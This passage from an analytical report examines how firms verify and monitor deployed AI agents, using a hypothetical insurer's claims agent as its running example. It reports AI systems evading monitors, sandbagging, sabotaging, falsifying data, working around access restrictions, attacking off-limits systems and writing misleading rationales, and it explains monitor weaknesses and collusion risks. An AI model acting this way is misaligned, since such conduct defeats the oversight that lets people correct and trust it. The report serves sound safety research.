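| What owners know about the agent's objective | They know it but cannot enforce what they want | They depend on verification to see what agents are doing |
| What limits verification | Its rising cost in money | Experts' time and experience |
| Why a firm verifies | To recover diverted capacity | To avoid paying for failures |
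| Alignment over time | The pull of the proxy is fixed unless the owner pays to weaken it | Alignment decays unless people maintain it |
| Wages | Adjust to what agents do | Given, in the core model |

The biggest disagreement is about whether the damage affects the firm itself. In Pinter's model, diverted capacity immediately reduces the firm's output, so owners want to verify even if no court will hold them responsible. For Catalini and colleagues, bad work looks like good work until much later, so the firm may be unaffected until then.

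Larkfield's paperwork agent fits the second description, since it closes every file on time. So do the coding agents that Ma and colleagues studied, which passed nearly all the tests without building a proper library. Pinter cites that experiment as an example of the problem, but a sponsor that saw only the test results would not have known anything was missing. His model probably fits best where diversion is visible in the accounts, such as a computing bill that grows faster than the work delivered.

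The models also differ on competition. Competition for workers restrains agents in the first, while pressure to keep up with rivals pushes firms to deploy agents they cannot check in the second. Catalini and colleagues suggest that competition could still help if buyers pay more for work that comes with trustworthy evidence of how it was produced, such as tamper-proof records of an agent's actions. This could matter when companies buy from each other, but a household choosing home insurance is unlikely to ask for an agent's logs, and it finds out how the insurer treats flood claims only after a flood.

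Despite these differences, both papers imply that firms will deploy too much AI relative to how well they check it if the damage spreads beyond the firm, at least in the single-industry version of Pinter's model. Catalini and colleagues treat any rise in the verified share as progress, whereas Pinter shows that verification can cost more than it is worth. He is right that the cost has to be counted, even if his reason for overspending is unconvincing. Neither model has been tested against data from real firms.

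### What the law could make a sponsor pay for

*Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) examines how much liability sponsors could face under US law. Much depends on whether a court sees an AI agent as a product or as something closer to an employee providing a service.

If an AI agent is a product, anyone it harms can sue any company in the supply chain. Courts usually apply strict liability, so the manufacturer is liable for a defect however careful it was. If the agent is more like a service, courts usually ask whether the people responsible took reasonable care. A sponsor could then be liable for choosing an unsuitable agent (negligent selection) or for failing to monitor it properly (negligent supervision). Even if the sponsor did nothing wrong itself, it could be liable for the agent's wrongs, as employers often are for those of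 their employees (vicarious liability). Gabison and Xian think agents become more like services as they gain autonomy.

These rules would give Larkfield quite different reasons to monitor:

| Rule | When Larkfield pays | Effect on its monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Strict product liability, with the developer paying | Only if its contract with the developer says so | Little reason to monitor |
| Negligent supervision | If it monitored less than a court thinks reasonable | Monitors up to that standard and no further |
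| Vicarious liability | Whenever the agent wrongs someone in the course of its work | Monitors as long as this prevents more harm than it costs |

Negligent supervision comes closest to a legal duty to monitor, but the standard depends on context, so Larkfield would have to guess what a court will consider reasonable for a technology this new. Vicarious liability avoids that guesswork, but it generally does not cover independent contractors, and courts decide who is a contractor partly by how much control the principal exercised. If courts applied the same test to AI agents, a sponsor might reduce its liability by supervising less.

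There is a reasonable case for making the developer pay, because, as Gabison and Xian note, sponsors often cannot recognise or fix a defect in an agent. Developers reply that they cannot estimate the risk they would be taking on, because they cannot foresee how each customer will use their agents. Gabison and Xian conclude that the two sides should divide the risk by contract, once courts and legislators have settled who is liable to begin with. For monitoring in particular, it makes sense for the sponsor to keep a substantial share of the risk, because it holds the case files and can find out what happened to the customers.

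These are all claims that people could bring. Gabison and Xian rely on hypothetical cases and laboratory findings because, they say, such agents were not yet in mass use. Their analysis does not show how often customers would win, how much sponsors would pay, or whether the threat changes how anyone monitors. The argument that verification budgets collapse depends on those amounts, so it remains a plausible prediction until somebody measures them.

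Liability also works poorly for the common loss in Pinter's model. A customer whose claim was wrongly declined knows whom to sue, but the common loss results from the combined actions of thousands of agents, and no single firm makes it noticeably more or less likely. In the survey of language models, he defined such a loss as one that destroys at least 5% of an economy's output, which is far more than most companies could pay even if a court could work out their share.

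### What insurance would add

Insurance could help with large losses but could also make monitoring worse. If Larkfield bought a policy that covered the whole €4 million, it would have no financial reason to prevent the loss. The insurer would then face the same hidden-action problem that Larkfield had with its freelance adjusters.

The effect reverses if the premium depends on monitoring. Ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, a fair premium would be €120,000 a quarter without monitoring (3% of €4 million) and €40,000 with it. Larkfield would spend €40,000 on monitoring to save €80,000 on its premium. The saving would be certain and arrive in the same quarter. If the premium came out of the operations manager's budget, even a manager with only short-term targets would want to monitor the agent.

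Catalini and colleagues expect insurance to work in roughly this way, with premiums making firms willing to spend more on verification. They also expect the best experts to gather in a few firms rich enough to guarantee the work of AI agents, which could leave other sponsors without good verification. To price the risk, insurers would first need standard incident reports and reliable records of what agents did.

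An insurer could not rely on records alone. Because losses are rare, it would have little history to work from and would have to judge the quality of Larkfield's monitoring directly. A premium discount for opening logs would work no better than a bonus for opening them.

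## What can monitoring reveal about objectives, as opposed to behaviour?

To judge Larkfield's monitoring, an insurer would need to know what monitoring can find. Larkfield can see what its claims agent did last quarter, but the insurer cares about what the agent will do in the next flood, which depends on the agent's internal objective. Evidence about that objective can come from logs of the agent's actions, its written reasoning, measurements inside the model, or an audit that looks for hidden objectives.

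### Logs of actions

An action log lists the files an agent opened, the tools it used, and the messages and payments it sent. Larkfield can read its own logs without asking anybody, and they may be enough to detect the worst conduct. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the company's tests of its flagship model, many highly destructive actions are incriminating enough that a monitor that sees only actions can flag them.

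Logs can also help narrow the list of candidate objectives if a reviewer chooses the right files. The validity and paperwork objectives lead to different decisions in only about 2% of ordinary files, so a random sample of ten has an 18% chance of including at least one such file. The two objectives differ far more often on flood claims, and a sample of ten of those has a 97% chance. Reviewing ten files takes a morning.

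But this only distinguishes between objectives that somebody has thought of. An agent that in effect favours well-written letters could get all ten right if those ten customers happened to write well.

Actions can also look the same whether an agent is unable or unwilling to do something. OpenAI gives the example of a model that performs badly at safety research. Its actions alone would not show whether it had failed on purpose.

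### Chain of thought

A model's chain of thought gives a reason for its action, and a second model, the monitor, reads it for signs of trouble. If Larkfield's agent wrote "no receipts, so decline" on file after file, the manager would see the paperwork rule stated explicitly. In 2025, a team led by the AI researcher Bowen Baker wrote that the method had shown early promise but needed more research into how to build and use the monitors, a judgement Rao and colleagues quote.

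OpenAI measures how well monitoring works with a set of tests that Guan and colleagues published in 2025. A model performs a task, a monitor answers a question about what the model did, and researchers compare that answer with the truth. In some tests, researchers add a hint to the task and ask the monitor whether it influenced the model's answer. In others, they ask the monitor which steps the model took on a problem with few valid solutions, or whether the model tried to cheat on a coding task. The score is roughly the share of cases with the behaviour that the monitor flags, multiplied by the share of cases without it that the monitor clears. A monitor that flags 80% of the first group and clears 90% of the second scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero.

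Monitors that could read the chain of thought did substantially better on these tests than monitors that saw only actions, and they generally did better when the model wrote more. But Astra's chain of thought gives them less information than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the gap is because Astra writes less, and sometimes almost nothing. In three of the tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of similar length from the two models.

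It did not close in a test of destructive actions or in one based on health questions. In both, a change the researchers made to the task shifted Astra's answers, but the written reasoning gave an apparently unrelated rationale. This is worse than a short chain of thought for anyone trying to learn a system's objective. Larkfield's agent could decline claims because receipts are missing, but write a paragraph about policy exclusions each time. The manager would then be more confident in the wrong explanation than if she had read nothing.

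The monitor in these tests, GPT-5.6 Sol, has the same developer as Astra, so the two may share assumptions. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of a similar report by Anthropic, raises the same concern about that report and also argues that monitors of this kind miss any reasoning that the model doesn't write out.

A monitor can trust a model's written reasoning more if the model has little control over it. OpenAI measures this control by pairing a problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as writing only in lowercase. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. OpenAI does not know why Astra's rate is so much higher. It is fairly confident that its training put no significant direct pressure on the content of the reasoning,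 and quite confident that Astra's architecture is not responsible. Astra's control increased during training, and the increase is correlated with its ability to do more without writing any reasoning.

When researchers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform undetected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage. But OpenAI caught nearly all the sabotage with a monitor that saw both reasoning and actions and was tuned to miss as little as possible. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can hide reasoning it needs inside unrelated text. The risk may therefore be mostly limited to tasks that Astra can do without writing down its reasoning.

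OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which the company told the model to evade monitors, and that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. This is a fair response to the findings on evasion, but Astra's chain of thought also revealed less in the tests where nobody had asked it to hide anything.

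Part of the evidence that Astra behaves better is also a little circular. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, had each model continue them in simulation, and counted the serious flags. Astra received 34 and Sol 73. However, OpenAI judged misalignment from the chain of thought, so if Astra's chain of thought reveals less, some of the drop in flags may be due to missed misalignment. Tests that look at actions also favour Astra. In one test with very hard hacking problems, Sol mounted a substantial attack on an off-limits system in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. Astra's improvement is therefore probably real, but the flag counts are a poor measure of its size.

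OpenAI expects that if future models decline by similar amounts, it will soon be much less confident that its current monitors can detect many kinds of misbehaviour. It says it will not accept further decline beyond some limit, which it has not yet specified, without new ways to demonstrate alignment. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), outside experts fear that other companies will copy and extend Astra's "looped Transformer" design until nobody can read a model's reasoning steps at all. They do not necessarily think the design makes Astra's own reasoning harder to follow.

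### Measurements inside the model

As a language model processes text, each layer of its network represents each token as a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small formula that reads them. Researchers collect activations from examples that they have already labelled, such as honest and deceptive answers, and choose weights w and a constant c so that

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + c)))

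comes out near 1 for the deceptive examples and near 0 for the honest ones. Here h is the list of activations at one layer and one token, and w·h is their weighted sum. Whoever runs the probe needs the activations themselves, so the model's text is not enough.

Researchers first used probes to find out what information a network contains. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) recounts how they have since turned probes into monitors that detect high-stakes conversations and deceptive intent, often earlier and more efficiently than classifiers that read text. Probes need little extra compute because they reuse numbers the model has already computed. They are attractive mainly because they might catch what the model never writes down, and *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that they can do this for deception. To remove bias from the surrounding text, the researchers take the difference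 between a probe's scores when the model's reply begins with "Yes." and when it begins with "No."

A probe learns whatever distinguishes the two sets of examples it was trained on, which may not be deception. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), researchers checked for this by testing probes on honest and deceptive answers in eight styles, including pirate talk and sarcasm. They also compared each probe with a classifier that uses only the text, since a probe that does no better adds nothing. They then retrained some of the probes on four of the styles and tested them on the other four, to find out whether training could remove the probes' fragility.

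Even a good probe can raise mostly false alarms when deception is rare. Suppose the agent deceived someone in 10 of Larkfield's 10,000 claims a quarter, and a probe caught 90% of these with a false alarm rate of 1%. It would raise 9 correct alarms and about 100 false ones, so the manager would have to read about 12 flagged files for each case of deception found.

More importantly, even a perfect deception probe could miss the paperwork agent, because the agent isn't deceiving anyone. It could decline every flood victim who has no receipt and say openly that it is doing so. A probe for the objective itself would need labelled examples of each objective, and Larkfield would have little need for the probe if it already had those examples.

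*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that does not need labels, called the Jacobian lens. For each layer ℓ, the researchers calculate how a small change in the activations at token t would change the final layer's activations at that token and every later one, t′. They then average over tokens and over 1,000 texts:

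J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t.

Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ and then applying the model's last step for choosing words gives a ranked list of the words that the activation tends to make the model produce, now or later. Averaging across texts matters because a calculation on a single text would mix up the concepts the model is ready to express with how it is using them in that text.

The researchers tried the lens on two models trained to misbehave. One had learned to cater to the biases of the system that scored it, and the lens showed the words "reward" and "bias". The other tended to write malicious code, and the words the lens showed included "secretly" and "trick". The lens comes closer to revealing an objective than a deception probe does, because nobody had to specify what to look for.

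Still, a list of words may not show which objective an agent is pursuing. At Larkfield, "receipt" would probably rank high whether the agent was pursuing valid claims or complete paperwork, since it would have to read the receipts either way. Gurnee and colleagues describe the lens as imperfect. In its basic form it finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model, and it misses most of what the model represents. The researchers also knew what was wrong with both models before they applied the lens.

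Internal measurements may be more useful for telling a mistake from a knowing violation. Anthropic says in its system card for Mythos 5 that the model still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that internal analyses indicate it is aware at the time that they are transgressive. A sponsor that learned this about its own agent would know that clearer rules alone might not be enough.

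### Audits for a hidden objective

Marks and colleagues (2025) tested whether investigators could find a deliberately hidden objective. They trained a language model to exploit flaws in its reward, then trained it further to conceal this. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it. Success depended heavily on having samples of the training data, according to an account that Rao and colleagues quote, and the team without that data failed.

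The missing data plausibly made the difference, since a model picks up its objective from its training data, but with only one unsuccessful team it is hard to be sure. At Larkfield, an auditor could see from the 10,000 old files how closely validity and paperwork were correlated. In a later exercise by Taylor and colleagues (2025), investigators who could only talk to models could not reliably identify the ones that were underperforming on purpose, which also suggests that outsiders are at a disadvantage.

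Human teams are expensive, and they cannot repeat an audit once they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used an AI investigator. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. They also trained the models not to confess. The investigator, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any was right. It made 16 attempts for each combination of model and set of tools.

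| What the investigator had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation with the model | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Conversation, plus internal adjustments meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |
| Conversation, plus a helper model that wrote many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |

The five tools that gave access to the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that were relatively easy to audit, but made little difference or lowered it on harder ones. Models with the honesty adjustment often reported faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted time on them. In another case, an internal tool pointed to programming contest formats, a strong clue that the model was faking solutions to pass tests, but the investigator missed it and kept asking general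 questions about puzzles and code.

Success also varied with how the researchers had trained the model to have the hidden behaviour and not to confess it. It averaged 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that nobody knows which group future models will resemble. Their models may also be easier to audit than real ones, because the researchers deliberately trained one narrow behaviour into each.

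Every model in *AuditBench* had a planted behaviour, so the investigator could make ten guesses without penalty for the wrong ones. In a real audit, there may be nothing to find, and the sponsor would have to follow up each wrong guess. Many of the planted behaviours are also habits, such as flattery, so finding one is not the same as finding an objective.

Misalignment can also arise without anyone planting it. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) report that reward hacking led to wider misalignment in production training, the kind developers use for models they intend to release. If this can happen to a deployed agent, a sponsor that catches its agent gaming a quality check should look for other misalignment as well as repair the check.

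### When the model can tell that it is a test

All of this evidence is weaker if a model recognises a test and behaves differently in it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this recognition, known as evaluation awareness, in 12 models. Each model read 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and answered a few questions about where they came from. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more like a test than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones.

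Developers often count the times a model mentions in its reasoning that it may be in a test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the rate in safety tests with the rate in real traffic, which is a sensible way to spot unrealistic tests. The report also cautions that a model which never mentions a test may still have recognised one. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that simple probes could distinguish test prompts from real ones in all six models examined.

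It is less clear whether recognising a test changes what a model does. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites a study in which models could take more covert actions in tests after researchers removed reasoning about being evaluated. Gurnee and colleagues suppressed internal representations of words like "fake" and "fictional", which sometimes brought out malicious tendencies that the model had not otherwise shown. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), however, cites one study in which mentions of testing had limited effect on behaviour, and another in which only five of 25 models changed their rate of compliance with requests by more than 1% when they appeared to be under observation. The effect probably varies a lot between models, so a sponsor cannot assume that its own agent behaves the same when it recognises a test.

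Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, ran into this problem with Astra. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, across Apollo's tests at the highest reasoning setting, Astra's reasoning included references to being evaluated in 50.6% of samples. Because of this and the short time it had, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

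More realistic tests help, up to a point. For the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute compared its tests with real coding sessions by its staff. The researchers think some awareness of being tested may be unavoidable, because many of the risks they study arise only in high-stakes tasks that probably nobody uses models for yet. Even the coding tasks that OpenAI replayed differed slightly from the originals. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of them, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models.

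Evidence from production use avoids this difficulty, because Larkfield records the behaviour it cares about, whatever the agent takes the situation to be. The agent could even mistake real customers for fictional ones. The UK institute notes that in earlier security incidents, models acted outside their permitted scope after wrongly stating that parts of their surroundings were simulated. Only records from real use would show a sponsor that its agent was making this mistake with customers.

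In real use, nobody knows the right answers in advance, so Larkfield would have to investigate each flood claim to learn whether the agent had decided it correctly. Putting fake claims in the live queue would avoid this problem, and Larkfield can make them more convincing than a laboratory could because it has thousands of real claims to copy from.

### What a sponsor can see if it only rents the model

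*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the organisation that trains a model is often not the one that runs it for others, and that the user is usually a third party. Larkfield rents its model from the developer and uses it over the internet, so it has no access to much of the evidence.

| Evidence | Larkfield | The developer |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Full logs of its own cases, and what became of the customers | The traffic that passes through its systems, as far as contracts and privacy law allow |
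| Chain of thought | As much as the developer shows | All of it |
| Activations | None | All of them |
| Training data | The old claim files it supplied | All of it |
| Audits | Conversation, plus whatever else the developer's interface permits | Every method |

Professional evaluators can face the same limits. OpenAI gave Apollo access to Astra's chain of thought for two of its three days of testing. Apollo had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought and had to use the older GPT-5.5 for comparison. An ordinary customer is unlikely to get more access than Apollo did.

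The results from *AuditBench* are more encouraging for Larkfield, since the best tools there worked without access to the model's internals. However, some of them need an interface that lets the investigator write the start of the model's reply or give the model bare text to continue, and a developer may not offer this. Larkfield could instead run a model whose developer has published the weights. It would then have the activations and the whole chain of thought, but it would need staff who knew how to use them, and it might still not have the training data.

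The organisation could also ask the developer to look. But Rao and colleagues cite research showing that developers do not learn how customers use their models unless the customer monitors that use and shares what it finds, or the developer monitors it directly. They also report legal obstacles, because activity logs may contain personal data that nobody can lawfully share without consent, and because developers' privacy commitments to business customers may prevent sharing.

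Some developers monitor their customers' traffic. OpenAI now runs misalignment monitoring on everything Astra does with tools for outside customers, which might catch an agent that disabled a safeguard or copied data without permission. It would be much less likely to catch the paperwork agent, because its refusals all look like ordinary insurance work. Somebody would have to find out which of the declined claims were valid, and only Larkfield can send an adjuster to check them in person.

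## How do firms monitor the AI systems they run?

Larkfield cannot send an adjuster to every customer whose claim its agent declines, so it has to choose which decisions to check. Most of a working monitoring process is designed to help it choose well. The firm records what the agent does, selects some of the records, puts the most worrying first, and gives them to people who can judge them and have the power to stop the agent.

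### From the log to the off switch

Larkfield's record of a claim should include everything the agent had to work with, everything it did, and which version of the model it was running. Without the version, nobody could tell later whether a rise in refusals came from the flood or from the developer updating the model. The record must also stay open for months, because complaints and appeals arrive long after the agent has closed the file.

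Suppose that 1,000 of the quarter's 10,000 claims come from the flood, and that the agent gets 30% of these wrong but only 2% of the others. A random sample of 200 files would contain about 20 flood claims, six of them wrong, and a busy reviewer might put six mistakes down to chance. If she takes 100 flood claims and 100 others instead, she should find about 30 mistakes among the flood claims and 2 among the others, which is hard to overlook. She can't report 32 mistakes in 200 files as an error rate of 16%, though, because she deliberately over-sampled the worst group. Weighting each group by its real size gives

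(0.30 × 1,000 + 0.02 × 9,000) / 10,000 = 4.8%.

Larkfield would do better to group suspicious decisions by the reason for them before ranking them. Suppose it scores each decision by multiplying the chance that it is wrong by the money at stake. A €4,500 payment with a 30% chance of being wrong scores €1,350, and so ranks above a €600 refusal with a 60% chance, which scores €360. But if the agent has refused 300 such claims for the same reason, the refusals together score €108,000, and ranking file by file would leave all of them at the bottom of the list.

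To stop the agent, Larkfield could hold a single payment, send all flood claims to human adjusters, or suspend the agent altogether. It should decide beforehand who may take each step and who would handle the claims in the meantime. Some organisations have not made these decisions. At the workshops that Rao and colleagues draw on, participants said it was unclear what the plan was once a monitor had detected an anomaly, and asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?"

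### OpenAI's monitor for its coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the AI agents that write and run code for its own staff. Tarre explains in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) that these agents are a sensitive case because they can use some of the company's systems, read the code behind its safeguards, and in some cases try to change those safeguards. OpenAI is both the developer and the sponsor of these agents, so it has all the evidence that Larkfield lacks.

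After a session ends, OpenAI's monitor uses a model called GPT-5.4 Thinking to read all of it, including the user's messages, the developer's instructions, the agent's chain of thought, and its tool calls and their outputs. The model looks for behaviour that departs from what the user intended or breaks the company's security and compliance rules. OpenAI doesn't sample sessions, and it says less than 0.1% of traffic goes unmonitored, mainly from bespoke or local set-ups. Within 30 minutes of a session ending, the monitor gives any suspicious case a category and a severity level and alerts the teams responsible. People read only the sessions that look problematic, which OpenAI argues limits how much of its employees' work other people see.

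Over five months, OpenAI's monitor reviewed tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 raised alerts of moderate severity, many of them from OpenAI staff deliberately testing the system. A safety oversight team and a security incident team reviewed the alerts. No real session reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming. These figures all come from OpenAI.

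The monitor mostly found agents that too readily worked around restrictions to finish a task, especially when the wording of a request encouraged it. In one case, OpenAI's instructions had encouraged an agent to keep trying to get past an access restriction. OpenAI rewrote the instructions, which suspending the agent would have left unchanged. Similar incidents became rarer but did not stop.

OpenAI also said it had seen no evidence of motivations beyond the original task, such as self-preservation. An OpenAI researcher who worked on the monitor later put this more carefully, agreeing that the agents' goals seem short-sighted and don't appear to extend beyond the session. He described the main type of misalignment as an obsession with completing the task or seeming to complete it. The difference between those two objectives matters a great deal to a sponsor, because an agent that aims to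 complete the task may need firmer limits, while one that aims to appear to complete it will also cheat even when no restriction blocks it. Counting alerts by severity does not show which objective a company's agents have.

### Can a model review its own kind?

Some readers objected to OpenAI using its latest model to monitor itself, because a scheming model might decide not to report a copy of itself. The researcher agreed that OpenAI needs to watch for and measure collusion. He still thinks it makes sense to rely mainly on the most powerful models for now, partly because the misbehaviour OpenAI sees is over-eagerness. He added that OpenAI runs several monitors over every session, including some older models.

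Extra monitors help only if they make different mistakes. If two monitors each miss 10% of problems and their errors are unrelated, only 1% of problems will get past both. If they have the same blind spots, 10% still will. An older model from the same company probably falls between these two cases, since it is less likely to collude with its successor but may have learned from much of the same data.

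Another objection was that the evidence that the monitor works is weak. OpenAI reported that the monitor flagged every session that employees had separately reported, as well as others that nobody had. But employees report what they happen to notice, and those are likely to be the easier cases. Suppose there were 20 such reports. Even if employees noticed problems at random, a monitor that missed 14% of all problems would have about a 5% chance of catching all 20. The monitor also scored perfectly in a test where an agent tried to sabotage code changes, but OpenAI concedes that this test is easier than real use in several ways.

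The researcher replied that an agent would first have to think of a way to evade the monitor, and that its chain of thought would probably reveal the plan. That was a fair answer in March, when OpenAI's models seemed to have little control over their written reasoning, but it is weaker now because GPT-6 Astra has much more. The researcher also said that testing the monitor against models trained to obscure their reasoning was a high priority. Tarre notes that OpenAI acknowledged it could not yet confidently measure how much the monitor misses in real traffic.

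### How many alerts can people read?

Even an accurate monitor can produce more alerts than anybody has time to read. If 100 of 10 million sessions contain a real problem, a monitor that catches 90% of the problems and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other sessions will raise 90 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Reviewers would have to open roughly 112 sessions for each real problem they find. At 15 minutes a session, reviewing every alert would take about 2,500 hours, or three people working full-time for five months.

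A better catch rate would hardly change this. A monitor that caught all 100 problems would add ten true alarms and still raise 10,000 false ones. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% would remove about 9,000 false alarms, but the usual way to do that is to set a stricter threshold, which also lets more real problems through. Tired reviewers also miss problems. If, after so many false alarms, they dismiss one true alarm in three, the firm catches 60 problems instead of 90.

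OpenAI's 1,000 moderate alerts are a much lighter load. Even if "tens of millions" means only 20 million sessions, that is one alert per 20,000 sessions, or about 46 a week. This low count doesn't prove that the agents behave well, because a monitor with a very strict threshold would also produce it. To tell which explanation is right, OpenAI would need to know how much bad behaviour the monitor misses.

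A firm can also add a slower, more thorough monitor behind the quick one. Suppose it examines only the flagged sessions, keeps 95% of the true alarms and clears 99% of the false ones. People then have about 186 sessions to read, nearly half of which contain a real problem. The system now misses 14 or 15 problems in 100 instead of 10, which seems acceptable. But this assumes that the slower monitor has more information, such as the purpose of the task or what the agent did in earlier sessions. Without it, the slower monitor may repeat the quick one's mistakes.

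### What OpenAI has changed since March

OpenAI has rebuilt its system in roughly this way. The March monitor reviewed a session only after it ended, so if an agent broke a rule in the first minute of a 12-hour session, the alert might come more than 12 hours later. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published in July, describes a monitor that follows a long session while it is running. It evaluates the whole sequence of actions, because steps that each look acceptable can lead to an unacceptable result. If it detects signs that the agent is getting round a restriction, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

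OpenAI tested this by replaying a small set of earlier tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI made the first version cautious and has since tuned the safeguards to interrupt less. The weak point is probably the user, who knows best what she asked for but also wants it finished. At Larkfield, the equivalent would be to ask the operations manager whether the claims agent should carry on.

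OpenAI announced new rules in August, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) acknowledges that the earlier monitoring did not cover every training run and other workload in which models used tools, because the company had concentrated on those it considered riskiest. Under the new rules, an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary goes to the safety, security and research teams, who decide whether to pause the activity. OpenAI expects them to pause it unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. Uncertainty is now enough to stop the work, whereas in most organisations someone has to prove that there is a problem first.

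OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors, though this varies a lot between workloads.

By late October, OpenAI's monitoring system had four automated layers followed by a human response, according to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains how they fit together. Probes inside the model do a first screening that uses little compute and allows some false alarms. A reviewer model then reads the agent's recent reasoning and actions. If it finds something suspicious, an investigating agent looks up the purpose of the task, reconstructs what happened, and can run code in an isolated environment to check the evidence. Separate investigating agents handle security, where somebody may have to intervene at once, and alignment. Internal coding sessions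 skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer model, now at the end of each turn. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

OpenAI also sends the reviewer model a random 5% of the activity that the probes have cleared. A sample this small will catch few of the bad sessions that the probes miss. If they miss ten, there is only a 40% chance that the sample includes any of them. The sample is more useful for estimating how much the probes miss, although that is also hard when problems are rare. Suppose the reviewer model read 500,000 of 10 million cleared sessions and found nothing wrong. Even if it never overlooked a problem, there could still plausibly be up to 60 bad sessions among the 10 million.

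Business Today reports in *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* that OpenAI tested its new system by replaying recorded activity from the Hugging Face attack. The system raised an alert more than 30 hours before the point where the agents had broken in. That is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew what this attack looked like when it built the system. A real breach in September is better evidence because it was new. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later.

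Two non-profit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, assessed an earlier version of OpenAI's monitoring system, as it stood on or before 21 July, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They found several weaknesses and estimated that, for GPT-5.5 and models of equal or greater power, only 75% to 94% of the traffic from OpenAI's internal agents fell within the system's scope, CNA reports in *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. OpenAI's claim in March to cover more than 99.9% is consistent with this estimate because the two figures count different traffic, but the difference shows how much a coverage figure depends on what the company counts. OpenAI says it has since fixed the weaknesses in the safeguards it uses in production, but the evaluators have not verified this. The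 company now says it monitors all internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

### What NIST heard from practitioners

Few sponsors have OpenAI's staff or its access to the inside of the model. Rao and colleagues describe the difficulties more broadly in their NIST report, AI 800-4. In April and May 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three online workshops, one with 33 people from federal agencies, one with 26 outside experts, and the largest with 157 people. (These add up to 216, but the report gives a total of over 250.) Two reviewers then sorted the participants' remarks by theme, working from notes because nobody had recorded the meetings. The team did the same with excerpts from 87 papers.

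This is a good way to learn what people who work on monitoring struggle with, but it can't show how many firms have each problem or what a typical sponsor does. The material stops in June 2025, before OpenAI published anything about the monitor described above.

The report divides monitoring into six categories. The examples in the right-hand column are for Larkfield.

| Category | Question in the report | What Larkfield might check |
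|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | How often an adjuster agrees with the agent |
| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | Outages and failed payments |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to humans and high quality? | Whether customers understand their refusal letters |
| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Forged documents designed to mislead the agent |
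| Compliance | Does it adhere to relevant regulations and directives? | Legal deadlines for decisions |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether wrongful refusals fall mostly on poorer households |

No category covers the system's objectives. Rao and colleagues put questions about scheming under security, alongside hacking and misuse. The paperwork agent isn't attacking anybody, so its problem would come under functionality, and by most measures it still works as intended. Larkfield could still find the problem through functionality monitoring if it checked enough flood claims, but that monitoring doesn't prompt anyone to ask which objective would explain the mistakes.

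A sponsor that used the six categories as a checklist could complete it without asking what its agent is in effect pursuing. It would be unfair to criticise the categories heavily for this, because they came from what participants and papers talked about and are meant to organise a discussion, not to serve as a checklist. Rao and colleagues also say that the categories overlap.

### What gets in the way

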